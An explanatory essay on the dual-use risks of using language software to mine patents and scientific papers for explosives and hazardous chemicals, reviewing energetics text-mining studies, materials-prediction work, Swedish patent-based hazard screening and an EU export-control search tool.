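# Dual-use risks of mining patents and scientific papers for explosives and other hazardous chemicals

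## Patents, energetic materials and machine reading

Chemists and engineers publish much of what they learn about chemicals in patents and scientific papers, far more than any one person could read. Software can process these documents in bulk, and over the past decade or so researchers have used it to find which chemicals are mentioned in connection with which uses, such as colouring cloth, treating pain or storing electricity. Some of the chemicals in the same documents are explosive or poisonous. Can software identify those too, and does it matter if it can?

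Anyone can already read these documents, so mining them with software may add little risk. But a fact is easier to use at the top of a short list than somewhere in millions of pages. How much risk mining adds depends on what the documents contain, what the software does with them, and how much work remains after a chemical's name is found.

### Energetic materials

An energetic material is a substance that releases stored chemical energy quickly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Thermite Research Heats Up* lists three families: explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics. An energetic material carries its own oxidizer, either as a separate ingredient in a mixture, as in gunpowder, or in the same molecule as the fuel, as in TNT. Petrol also stores plenty of energy, but it needs oxygen from the air to burn.

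Energetic materials have everyday industrial uses as well as military ones. Coal mining has been the main use of explosives in the United States, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Explosives Statistics and Information*, and quarries, other mines and construction firms also use them. Explosives consumption has risen and fallen with those industries. Propellants launch rockets and inflate airbags. They also fire shells and bullets, according to *Monique McClain* (2023), an Innovators Under 35 profile of an engineer who works on them.

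The literature on energetic materials is large and legitimate, and so is its readership. Mining engineers and car-safety engineers both have reason to search it, so the subject of a search alone is weak evidence of the searcher's purpose.

### What a patent discloses

A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date, in exchange for disclosing the technical information to the public. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, an application must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to replicate it. An inventor who wants to keep the details private can treat the invention as a trade secret instead, but gives up the patent's protection and risks someone else patenting the same thing.

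A patent can cover a compound or a process for producing one. The invention must be new, not obvious to a specialist, and have some industrial use. A chemical patent therefore tends to contain the name of a substance, a way of obtaining it and a statement of its use. A scientific paper may contain all three, but the law doesn't require it.

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, or publish the patent when they grant it, and many put the documents online for free. WIPO notes that the technical information in them often appears in no other kind of publication. A patent is often the first public record of a new compound. Thorne and Akhondi (2020), in *Word Embeddings for Chemical Patent Natural Language Processing*, observe that a compound may reach scientific journals only months or years later. Some governments can make exceptions to publication by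 imposing secrecy orders on inventions they consider sensitive.

A patent records a claim to an invention, and its grant does not certify that the product is safe, cheap or better than its rivals. Most patents cover improvements to existing inventions, so the same substances and uses recur in slightly different words. This repetition is tedious for human readers but helps methods that work by counting.

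Free access has also not made patents easy to use. WIPO still describes searching patents and analysing the results as skilled work, and suggests hiring a professional when an important business decision depends on the results. Language-processing software is relevant to this kind of work.

### Turning words into numbers

The software starts from a corpus, a collection of texts gathered for a computer to analyse. It works only from the pattern of words around each word, without a chemistry textbook or a list of which substances are dyes.

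Linguists noticed in the 1950s that this pattern carries a good deal of meaning. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word might read that people sauté ongchoi with garlic, serve it over rice and eat its leaves with salty sauces. The reader has seen "spinach", "chard" and "collard greens" in the same contexts, and can correctly guess that ongchoi, also called water spinach, is a leafy green vegetable.

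A word embedding expresses the same guess in numbers. It is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, and software computes these vectors so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar ones. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often the word occurs near other words. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Newer methods train a program to predict which words will occur near which others, then use the numbers it has learned as the vectors. These vectors are much shorter than those made from counts, and their individual numbers no longer have meanings that a person could state. Both versions need only running text, with no labels added by hand.

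Once words are vectors, a computer can measure how alike two of them are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in v by the number in the same position in w and adding up the results. The bottom is the length of v times the length of w, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means that they are at right angles. The score can be as low as −1 when a vector contains negative numbers, but counts are never negative.

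In this example, three invented substances have two numbers each. The first measures how strongly the substance's name is associated in text with words about colouring cloth, and the second measures the same for words about keeping food fresh. Dye A is (0.9, 0.1), dye B is (0.8, 0.2) and a preservative is (0.1, 0.9).

| Pair | Dot product | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye A and dye B | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.906 × 0.825 = 0.747 | 0.99 |
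| Dye A and preservative | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.906 × 0.906 = 0.82 | 0.22 |

The two dyes are close to each other, and the preservative is far from both. Dividing by length matters because common words have larger counts than rare ones. If authors wrote about dye B ten times as often in the same contexts, its vector would grow to (8, 2), but its direction would stay the same, and so would its score of 0.99 with dye A. A rarely mentioned substance can therefore score as very similar to a well-known one.

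The computer can then rank the vocabulary against one chosen word by calculating the cosine between that word and every other word and sorting the results.

Thorne and Akhondi did this with the painkiller ibuprofen. They compared the ten nearest words in embeddings built from chemical patents with those in embeddings built from biomedical and materials-science texts. The patent embeddings returned only names of drugs and other chemicals. The others mixed in words like "topical", "placebo" and "mg", and one included "extinct" and "slightly". Even the patent lists need careful reading. In the patent embedding that did best on the paper's other test, the nearest word to ibuprofen was an Alzheimer's drug, followed by an anti-nausea drug and then aspirin. Part of the reason may be that Thorne and Akhondi restricted the candidates to words in a small test text. The lists also differed. Shared substances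 made up 54% of all those named in the two most similar lists, and 11% in the two least similar.

A high score shows a statistical association between two words in one corpus, and a different corpus can give a different association. It does not prove that a chemical works for a use. Words can also be close for different reasons. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similarity from relatedness. Coffee and cups have almost nothing in common, but the words appear together because people drink coffee from cups. Likewise, a solvent that chemists use to make a dye could score high with the dye without colouring anything. A sentence reporting that a compound failed as a preservative still puts the compound's name near the word "preservative". Simpler embeddings also give each spelling a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory.

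A more basic difficulty is recognising the chemical names in a text, which Thorne and Akhondi also tested. Their best system reached an F1 score of about 72% and their weakest 27%. The F1 score combines the share of names a system found with the share of its finds that were correct. The test text held only 50 labelled items, so the exact scores are unreliable, and the models of 2020 were far smaller than today's.

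### From ranking words to answering questions

An embedding returns only a ranked list of words. A person has to choose the starting word, know enough chemistry to discard meaningless results, and check the documents to find out why two words are close in the embedding.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. In an example from a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The system picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again, so it can write text of any length.

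A model trained to predict the next word can answer questions because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most probable next word is "Charles", and after that, "Darwin". To predict well across a huge corpus, the model has to learn many facts about the world as well as grammar. Developers then train it further on hundreds of thousands of examples of questions with answers and instructions with responses. These models are built on a far larger scale than embeddings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

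Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* explains that a large language model contains embeddings as its lowest layer, which act as its dictionary. The layers above combine them to handle grammar and reasoning. A language model takes less effort and skill to use than an embedding alone, because the user can ask a question in ordinary words, paste in a long document, and follow up on anything unclear, instead of having to interpret a column of names. But its errors can be harder to notice. A bad entry in a ranked list often looks bad, as "extinct" does beside ibuprofen, whereas a language model can state something false as fluently as something true.

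### Locating, designing and making

Reports that "AI can find dangerous chemicals" may refer to locating a known chemical in text, designing a new one by computer, or making one in a laboratory or factory. Much confusion comes from treating these as the same activity. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (Morgan and Jacobs, 2020) reviews all three, and its examples show how little their methods have in common.

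Locating a substance means using a computer to find an existing written description of it or connect that description with others. Morgan and Jacobs mention a book on lithium-ion batteries that a program compiled from more than 150 research papers. Such a book can save a reader weeks, but all its chemistry was already in print.

Design relies mostly on data about structures and properties. In inverse design, a chemist specifies the desired properties and a program proposes candidates, which may not appear in any document. Such predictions had led researchers to promising new solar-cell materials by 2020. One project found new heat-resistant polymers starting from data on just five materials. A proposed structure remains a hypothesis until someone produces the substance and measures its properties.

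Making a chemical requires ingredients, equipment and skill, and parts of this work have also been automated. Morgan and Jacobs describe one robot that predicted the outcome of untried chemical reactions with more than 80% accuracy and ranked which to attempt next, and another that learned to control the growth of carbon nanotubes. Both were purpose-built machines in research laboratories, and someone who has only a list of chemical names is far from having one.

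These activities overlap in places. Researchers have used text mining to collect the published production conditions for 30 families of oxide materials, so a search can find a method as well as a name. Embeddings can also suggest a known material for a use that nobody has yet tried, which is partly locating and partly design. But someone still has to carry out a written method, and success at one of these activities is weak evidence of success at the others. A program's ability to rank words well doesn't show whether its user could produce any of the substances on the list, let alone handle them safely.

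### Dual use

Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Everything described so far is dual-use. A propellant can inflate an airbag or fire a shell. Anyone can read the patent disclosure that lets a competitor improve on an invention. The cosine formula scores two words the same way whether they name dyes or poisons.

Nearly every branch of chemistry is dual-use, and so is a library catalogue, so the label alone is little help in judging risk. How worrying a case is depends on how much the tool adds to what a person could do without it, how bad the possible harm is, and how much honest users would lose under a restriction. Jurafsky and Martin advise people who build language technology to consider whom they are designing a system for, and whether they should be working on a different task. This choice is already a practical one for explosives, because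 researchers have applied these methods to the literature on energetic materials.

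## What studies of the explosives literature have shown

Few published studies have applied language processing to explosives and other energetic materials. VanGessel, Perry and colleagues (2024), a US Navy team, knew of only two before their own, *Natural Language Processing for Knowledge Discovery and Information Extraction from Energetics Corpora*, which first appeared in a specialist journal in November 2023. All three studies come from one circle of researchers in and around Maryland. Ruth Doherty, a chemist, co-wrote the first study and labelled the documents for the second, and the Navy team reused those labelled documents in the third. The three studies are therefore closer to one research programme than to three independent confirmations of the same result.

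These studies were all meant to help specialists keep up with their reading. Scientific output has doubled roughly every nine years since 1945, and research on energetic materials draws on physics, chemistry and several kinds of engineering.

### Associations in patents and conference papers

The first study, *Using Natural Language Processing Techniques to Extract Information* (Elton, Turakhia and colleagues, 2019), came from the University of Maryland and the Energetics Technology Center (ETC), a non-profit in Indian Head, Maryland. The US Office of Naval Research paid for much of it. The team wanted to link chemicals to each other, to their properties and to their uses without asking experts to label text by hand, which is slow and expensive. For one medical dataset, specialists had to mark the chemicals and diseases in 1,500 articles. Software trained on labels from one field also often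 works poorly in another.

Elton and colleagues built word embeddings from patents and conference proceedings on energetic materials, then compared the names of six explosives, three binders (the plastics and waxes that hold an explosive mixture together) and ten chemical elements. In the patent text, the explosives had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another and 0.22 with the elements.

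The team repeated the comparison with a second kind of embedding and with the proceedings. The explosives' similarity to one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, and their similarity to the elements from 0.13 to 0.27. The scores depended on the method and the text, but the explosives were always much closer to one another than to the elements.

This is a fairly easy test, because names like "oxygen" and "iron" turn up in all sorts of sentences and it would be odd if they behaved like the names of explosives. The binders are a harder case because, although they aren't explosives, manufacturers combine them with explosives in the same product. In the patent text, the binders scored 0.50 with the explosives. Elton and colleagues describe the groups as only weakly clustered. One of their plots showed a few small clusters of explosives, but the team could find no meaning in them.

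The embeddings did better with synonyms. An explosive may have an abbreviation, an older common name and a long systematic name, and a search for one will miss documents that use another. Synonyms often appeared among the five words most similar to a given name. They tended to rank higher when the team used only patents, perhaps because the patent text was cleaner. Chemical reference works list synonyms too, so this result is mainly a check that the method works. The check is useful because nobody had labeled the names as synonyms for the software.

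### Errors in the first system

Searches for chemicals associated with a particular use gave much messier results, and many of the top ones were irrelevant. A filter meant to keep only chemical names let through "missile" and "bullet". A stricter filter, for names of likely energetic materials, still let through "missile", along with the initials of a government laboratory and the abbreviation for a grinding technique. The researchers had to go back to the documents to learn what the abbreviations stood for. They published results for three sample uses but did not count how many were right, so the paper gives no overall error rate for these searches.

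The software also missed many chemical names, a problem that Thorne and Akhondi had found in their tests on patents. It recognised one long-known explosive as a chemical in only 9 of 5,098 occurrences, but another in 1,749 of 1,960. Elton and colleagues found that the software could spot names in sentences but not in lists, which explains some of the missed names. It most likely also mistook the English word "and", written in capital letters, for a chemical, as "AND" was the third most frequent "chemical" in the corpus.

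Missed names probably made the system weakest with little-known substances, where a specialist would have the most to gain from it. The software could list a chemical whose name occurs thousands of times even if it recognised the name only occasionally, but it could easily miss every occurrence of a name that appears in only two or three documents.

The classifier, a program that sorts chemicals into energetic and non-energetic, raised far more false alarms on names from the corpus than it had in testing. The team trained it on 617 known energetic materials and 1,128 other chemicals, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. On the held-back chemicals, it was 98% accurate and wrongly flagged only 2% of the non-energetic ones. After the false alarms on the corpus, the team had to adjust it by hand to make it more cautious about flagging chemicals. They give no figure for its accuracy after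 that change.

Part of the explanation is probably that most of the non-energetic examples in the training data were pesticides and other farm chemicals. A program can learn to tell explosives from pesticides quite well without having a good basis for judging a plastic, a solvent or a scrap of text that isn't a chemical at all. The 98% figure measures how well the program handled new chemicals similar to those it was trained on.

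A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading when energetic chemicals are rare. They made up over a third of the chemicals in the team's dataset, but a general collection of documents might contain 1,000 chemicals, of which only 20 are energetic. A classifier that found all 20 but wrongly flagged 2% of the other 980 would raise about 20 false alarms, so about half of the chemicals it flagged would not be energetic, even though its accuracy was 98%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would raise 98 false alarms, and someone would have to check 118 chemicals to find the 20 energetic ones.

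The most frequent names in the corpus were mainly explosives chemists have known for decades. This is expected, because these methods learn from repetition and authors write most about familiar substances. Elton and colleagues present the system only as a research aid and do not discuss misuse.

### Sorting papers by subject

In *Assessing the trade-off between prediction accuracy and interpretability for topic modeling*, Puerto, Kellett and colleagues (2022) had the more modest aim of using software to sort abstracts by subject. The four subjects were measuring the properties of energetic materials, simulating them by computer, modifying them, and producing them.

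The team first needed correct labels to test against, and these were surprisingly hard to get. Doherty sorted 700 abstracts into nine subjects, and the team kept the 474 that fell into the four they wanted. A second chemist then labelled the 474 independently, following written rules the two had drawn up. The two chemists agreed on 258, or 54%. Many papers belong to more than one subject, so a disagreement didn't necessarily mean that either chemist was wrong.

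The team kept only those 258 abstracts. This gave them cleaner labels but removed the papers that two experts had found ambiguous. A program that does well on the remaining abstracts would probably do worse on the unfiltered literature.

Puerto and colleagues compared three ways of turning an abstract into numbers. The simplest was a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. The others were word embeddings and a small language model already trained on general text. All three had nearly identical accuracy, well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four subjects. The language model had the highest precision (the share of its labels that were correct), while the topic model had the highest recall (the share of each subject's abstracts that it found).

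The methods differed more in how often a chemist could make sense of the words behind their labels. For each abstract, another program listed the words that had most influenced the label. A chemist on the team read 86 of these lists and rejected any whose words were too vague or fitted another subject better. The chemist accepted 78% of the lists for the language model, 65% for the topic model and 59% for the embeddings.

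One abstract, which described a theoretical study of how a molecule breaks down, shows how labelling can go wrong. It belonged under computer simulation, and the language model put it there. The topic model put it under measurement by a narrow margin. The embeddings led to the label for modifying materials, partly because the abstract contained the word "process", which referred to a reaction.

These percentages rest on one chemist's judgement of a small sample, and the chemist had also helped to label the data. The gap between 78% and 65% is about 11 abstracts. The result is still a useful warning that methods with almost the same accuracy can give reasons of quite different quality. Someone who sees only the accuracy figure can't tell which correct answers the software reached through reasoning a chemist would trust.

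### The Navy study

VanGessel and colleagues, at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Indian Head Division, worked with far more text, about 80,000 paragraphs and abstracts, in a study that the Navy cleared for public release. Gathering the text was difficult even for a navy laboratory, because the field has no central library, publishers block automated copying, files come in awkward formats, and the government restricts some material. The team says the collection is probably incomplete, and it was about a hundred times smaller than the corpora used to train other scientific language models of the period.

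They used the same three families of method as Puerto and colleagues, and asked an expert to examine the results of each. The paper shows twelve of the topic model's word groups. The expert could name a theme for ten, such as the behaviour of shock waves in air. The other two were meaningless, and one of them grouped "best", "interval" and "rolling". The team chose which groups to show, so ten out of twelve is not the model's success rate. The embeddings also grouped related technical words, but they contained errors from badly converted documents, including "shook" for "shock".

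VanGessel and colleagues tested the language model by hiding pieces of words in sentences and measuring how often it predicted them correctly. The original model, trained on general text, scored 58%, and further training on the energetics corpus raised this to 66%. Models that other researchers had adapted to biomedicine and to materials science scored only 41%, lower than the general models. VanGessel and colleagues conclude that specialised knowledge does not carry over easily between sciences. That may be right, but models also differ in how they divide words into pieces, so the hidden pieces were not necessarily the same for each. The energetics model still failed on some basic chemistry. In a sentence about molecules that contain a benzene ring, it filled the gap with "examples" instead of "aromatics", which the biomedical model predicted correctly.

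The team then sorted the same 258 abstracts into the same four subjects. The topic model was right 59% of the time, the embeddings 74% and the specialised language model 76%. For comparison, the team wrote a simple program that looked for the subjects' names in each abstract and chose whichever came first. It was right 41% of the time, partly because some abstracts contained none of the names.

The scores varied by 7 to 9 percentage points between rounds of testing, each using only about 50 abstracts, so the two-point difference between the embeddings and the specialised model means very little. Most of the other language models tested also scored above 70% without any training on explosives texts, so the large specialised corpus added little on this task. The comparison with the simple program is more reliable, but that program was a weak baseline, and a librarian with a good search engine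 would have been harder to beat.

VanGessel and colleagues write that their best model's performance rivals the rate at which human experts agree with each other. The comparison favours the model because the two chemists agreed on 54% of the original 474 abstracts, and the model was tested only on abstracts from that 54%.

### What the studies did not test

The three studies show that software can recover real associations from technical text without hand-labelled examples. It can learn that two names belong to the same substance, that texts describe explosives in similar ways, and roughly what a paper is about. The sorting tests needed labels only for the last step. Both VanGessel and colleagues and Elton and colleagues accurately describe their work as a proof of concept.

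None of the studies shows that these methods reveal unknown hazards. Each team began with documents that specialists had already selected because they were about energetic materials. Finding explosives in such a collection is much easier than finding one in the whole patent literature, and none of the teams tried to search the whole literature. The teams also didn't test any unexpected associations in a laboratory.

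The studies also provide no evidence that the methods help someone without training. Experts chose the documents, supplied the labels, deciphered the abbreviations and discarded the nonsense. No team gave its software to a beginner or measured whether it helped specialists work faster, although it would plausibly save them some time.

### Later work

The Office of Naval Research kept funding automated tracking of energetics research. Shephard's *ONR picks partner to raise awareness of energetics* reports a $7.72 million contract with ETC, due to finish in October 2023, with an option that could raise the total to $15.61 million. Part of the money was for tracking research around the world, and the rest was for a national study of the field and for helping defence laboratories commercialise their work.

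ETC set out to build a tool that would take in papers, notes and audio recordings, summarise them and map the relationships between materials. Durant (2024), an ETC programme manager, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that the tool's parts were at different stages of development. Durant thought it was easier to identify useful documents than to bring them into the system, because every publisher has its own licensing rules.

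*Machine-Assisted Discovery & Invention*, an undated ETC project page, describes a later stage, when ETC had combined information from technical literature with molecular data to improve predictions of the properties of energetic materials. ETC delivered these tools to the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Indian Head and shared capabilities with army and Department of Energy laboratories. This suggests that the customer found the work useful. But the page gives no error rates or test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tools overcame the problems of 2019.

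In *Data Optimization Strategies for Machine Learning of Energetic Materials*, a review from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Liu, Zhang and Pang (2025) call scarce and inconsistent data the "core bottleneck" for machine learning on these materials. The review is about predicting properties, which requires reliable measurements. Better text-mining software could collect more of the published measurements, but it can't supply those that nobody has made or released.

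The reading software has changed a great deal. According to *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026), a review of work across materials science, large language models increasingly read documents, extract data and check results in one process. VanGessel and colleagues had noted that the largest models of 2023 were about a thousand times the size of the older kind they were using. Current models would probably avoid many of the mistakes described here, such as taking "missile" for a chemical or being misled by the word "process". The error rates in these three studies come from software used between 2019 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

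## Uses in materials research, chemical safety and export control

The explosives studies tested whether software could recover what specialists already knew. Materials scientists have tried using the same kind of software to suggest new uses for materials. Government bodies have used text mining to spot hazardous chemicals before they reach consumers and to see which institutions publish on sensitive technology. Restricting the mining of technical literature could put any of this work at risk.

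### Predicting materials from old abstracts

In the best-known study, *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) built word embeddings from about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. In these embeddings, the five materials most similar to a common battery material were all battery materials of the same type.

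The team then turned to thermoelectrics, materials that convert heat into electricity. They ranked materials by how similar their names were to the word "thermoelectric". Some materials near the top had never appeared in an abstract with that word or any other term that would mark them as thermoelectrics. They ranked highly because they appeared near other words associated with thermoelectrics. One compound, for example, tended to occur near "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are both closely associated with thermoelectrics.

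To check whether these were coincidences, the team compared the ranking with physics calculations. Other researchers had already computed the power factor, one of the main components of thermoelectric performance, for thousands of compounds. The ten highest-ranked candidates had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The ranking also agreed fairly well with laboratory measurements of 83 materials, with a correlation of 59%, compared with 31% for the physics calculations. This second comparison is weaker evidence of prediction, because the software's training text probably included abstracts that described some of those 83 materials favorably.

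In their most persuasive test, Tshitoyan and colleagues made 18 smaller collections, each ending in a different year between 2001 and 2018, and built a separate embedding from each. From each embedding, they took the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics and checked the later literature. Researchers were on average eight times as likely to study one of these materials within five years as to study a random one.

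Random materials are a weak comparison because many could not be good thermoelectrics. The team also compared their picks with random materials that have a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. Against these, the advantage fell from eightfold to threefold, which is still substantial.

Of the software's top five picks from the abstracts available before 2009, researchers reported one in 2012, and it became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers reported two more as promising about eight or nine years after the software would first have listed them. Nobody had studied the other two by 2019. Both contain expensive or toxic elements, and one had dropped well down the ranking as the team added newer abstracts.

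The historical test counts whether researchers later studied a material, and they also study materials that turn out to perform poorly, so the software may partly have been predicting where scientists would look next. The power factors suggest that it did more than that, but they were calculated rather than measured. The method produces a list of leads, and in Berkeley Lab's account of the work, team member Anubhav Jain reasonably describes it as a way to find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

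This thermoelectrics study matters more for judging risk than any of the explosives studies because it shows that a ranking can contain a useful association that no single abstract states. It doesn't show that the method would work equally well for hazards, because thermoelectrics have a large open literature and the team had thousands of calculated values to check against.

Larger models have not made such predictions automatic. In *Sampling Latent Material-Property Information From LLM-Derived Embedding Representations*, Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2024) found some information about material properties in embeddings from large language models, but only when they supplied the right context and made the right comparisons.

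### Turning papers into databases

Most current work aims to copy measurements from papers into databases. Only a tiny share of published chemical data is in a form that computers can use directly. Researchers used to spend months writing a program to extract one kind of data, then had to start again for the next. *From Text to Insight* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues, 2024) says that a team using language models can often build a prototype at a two-day hackathon.

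In their October 2026 review, *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, Sundaram, Prusty and Batra put the precision and recall of leading extraction systems between the high 80s and mid 90s, in percent. At 90% precision, a database of 20,000 records would contain 2,000 wrong ones, and nothing in the records would show which they were. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that people still need to verify the data.

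Software for extracting data from papers on thermoelectric materials has improved substantially. An older system built on hand-written rules extracted 22,805 records from 60,843 articles, and about 82% of the records were correct. A newer system, which divides the work among several language-model agents, extracted 18,869 records from roughly 10,000 articles. Its records also contain more information, including details of crystal structure that the older ones lacked.

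Researchers have already used such databases. One team compiled 67,573 entries on magnetic materials, used them to train programs that predict the temperatures at which materials lose their magnetic order, and identified new candidates for high-temperature magnets. Another extracted more than a million records on polymers from 2.4 million articles, which no group of human readers could have done in a reasonable time.

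Accuracy drops when a model has to extract several related facts correctly. In one test on tables about polymer composites, OpenAI's GPT-4 identified more than 90% of the compositions correctly, but its F1 score for properties was only 42% when the value, unit and measurement conditions all had to match. Current models would probably score higher, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Sundaram and colleagues note that a more capable model often helps more than better instructions do.

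Production methods are harder to extract from papers than properties are. Authors spread the steps across a paper, refer readers to earlier papers for details, or call a condition "standard" without specifying it. A program must also match each quantity and condition to the right step. Systems built for a narrow task can still do well. One extracted about 26,000 production conditions for nearly 800 porous materials, with precision and recall of 90% or more, and its developers used the results to build a chatbot. The difficulty depends a lot on how consistently researchers in a field describe their methods, and it will probably shrink as models improve.

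### Early warning of hazardous chemicals

Regulators usually learn about a harmful chemical after it is already in shops and homes. Manufacturers used bisphenol A, for example, in plastics and the heat-sensitive paper of shop receipts before scientists established that it interferes with hormones. The European Union banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and from receipt paper in 2020, but manufacturers can switch to similar chemicals that the rules don't yet cover.

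Patents could give regulators earlier notice of hazardous chemicals, because they often describe a product several years before it is widely sold. In 2021 the Swedish Chemicals Agency and Sweden's patent office began a pilot project to test whether AI could find the relevant patents. The Chemicals Agency's *Non-toxic from the start thanks to AI-powered search of patent information* (2021) describes existing work on hazardous chemicals as largely reactive and expensive. The two agencies hired RISE, a Swedish research institute, to do the technical work for the project, which lasted four months and cost about 500,000 kronor.

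The agencies wanted an alternative to keyword searches, which had taken staff months. Such searches also require knowing the right words in advance, and RISE points out that this fails when both the substance and its use are new. The researchers trained several programs on European patents that an earlier project had linked to bisphenols, then used the programs to look for other patents with similar language.

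The best program found 96% of the relevant patents, and 91% of the patents it selected were relevant. (RISE's article *Non-toxic from the start through AI analysis of patent data* gives the same figures but swaps the terms precision and recall.) The researchers were surprised that fairly simple language technology worked so well.

The test behind those figures was easy because the irrelevant patents were chosen at random. A patent for a bicycle gear is easy to tell from one for a plastic bottle, but a chemical patent describing a similar product without bisphenols would be much harder to rule out.

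Relevant patents would also be much rarer in practice than in the test, so a larger share of the flagged patents would be false alarms, as with the explosives classifier. Assuming the test contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant patents, the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms for every correct find in a collection where one patent in a hundred was relevant. An agency might accept that, since checking eleven patents to find a relevant one is far quicker than reading a hundred, but it would need staff to check them.

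The pilot also did not test the agencies' main aim, which was to catch hazards that nobody had yet identified. The programs learned from known examples of bisphenols. Their success with that group makes the aim more plausible, but recognising a new kind of hazard is a different task.

Chemists often draw a molecule instead of naming it, but AI trained on ordinary pictures was no use for finding relevant patents, according to *Non-toxic from the beginning*, a record by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the pilot. Specialised software does better but is still unreliable. Umeå University's *Can AI help authorities identify hazardous chemicals earlier?* (2026) reports a test of three programs that convert drawings of molecules into searchable data. They were right 74% to 78% of the time on standard, well-drawn structures, but all three failed on 26 of 43 structures of PFAS, a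 family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that worries regulators.

A misread drawing could lead to needless precautions or cause a dangerous chemical to be missed. Fewer than 7% of the patents in the Umeå study contained such drawings, so text-based software can still be very useful without reading them. But a new compound may appear only as a drawing, and an early-warning system most needs to detect new compounds.

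The Swedish authorities continued this work after the pilot. *Preparing Large Scale Analysis of Patent Data* (ENCCS, 2022) describes how the Chemicals Agency was building large internal databases of patents in late 2022, with advice from ENCCS, a Swedish centre for high-performance computing. Progress since then looks gradual. In September 2026 Patrik Andersson, a co-author of the Umeå study, said that the image-reading technology was not ready to be "switched on tomorrow".

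### Mapping research against export controls

Export-control officials want to know who is working on a technology and with whom. The European Union keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge, and exporters need a licence to send many of them abroad. The rules can cover knowledge that a researcher shares by email or at a conference, as well as shipped equipment. Universities often have little experience with these rules.

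The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Liège built TIM Dual-Use, a free web tool that covers more than 50 million scientific abstracts, about 25 million patents and more than 77,000 EU-funded research projects. It sorts documents by control-list category, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion, and by emerging technology, such as quantum computing.

The tool shows lists of documents, with charts and maps of the organisations and countries behind them. A university can check whether its past work touched on controlled technology and decide which departments need training. A licensing authority can look at an institution's research partners before approving a transfer. The documents are already public, so the tool can't stop their release, but a university can use an old paper to identify similar work now under way.

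TIM Dual-Use relies on keywords, the method that RISE considered inadequate for new chemicals. Keywords suit export control better because the control list already names or describes what officials are looking for. Keyword searches still miss documents that use unexpected terms and return some that only mention a listed item. Sevini and Caponetti, two of the tool's developers, call its 200 or more searches a compromise in their guide, *TIM Dual-use web-platform*. The searches do not match the listed items one to one, and a technical expert always has to assess the results. A document that appears under a category is therefore not evidence that its authors broke a rule.

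*Analyzing Strategic Trade Compliance Tools* (2023), a review by the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of officials, academics and industry experts, calls TIM Dual-Use "fairly valuable" and its search engine very efficient. It also finds the results pages overloaded and recommends adding non-English sources. Some transfers leave no trace in patents or papers, such as those within a company or when a university hosts a foreign researcher.

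The review isn't fully independent, because the Commission funded the meeting behind it and the Liège unit that helped to build the tool organised that meeting. The review also gives no error rates. It is good evidence of the tool's purpose and the limits of its coverage, but weak evidence of its accuracy.

### Similar questions, different users

A regulator may ask which products contain a certain hazardous chemical, or which chemicals have a certain hazardous effect. Someone planning harm could ask either question in the same words. The software would compare the same texts and return the same list, so neither the method nor the wording of a single request reliably shows intent. Legitimate and harmful searches differ mostly in their context.

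| | Materials research | Swedish patent project | TIM Dual-Use | Someone seeking a harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Scientists and engineers | Two government agencies and their contractors | Licensing authorities, universities, companies | Could be anyone |
| Access | Depends on publishers' licences | Internal databases | Free and open to all | Whatever is public |
| Purpose | Better materials | Keeping hazardous chemicals out of products | Complying with export law | Causing harm |
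| What happens to the result | Researchers test it and often publish | Experts assess it, and regulation may follow | An expert assesses it, and the institution may seek a licence or train staff | No outside review |

Access is the easiest of these for a tool's owner to control, because the owner can ask users to register and check which institution they belong to. Purpose is much harder to verify, because the owner mostly has to take the user's word for it. The owner usually can't see what happens to the result either, unless the user works under an employer or regulator who reviews it.

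Restricting access can shut out legitimate users even when the restriction works as intended. TIM Dual-Use is open because its developers wanted to reach universities that know little about export control, and a long application process would put them off. Materials scientists work in thousands of universities and companies worldwide, so a rule that admitted only a few approved laboratories would exclude most of them. An environmental group or a small manufacturer looking for a safer ingredient might not qualify.

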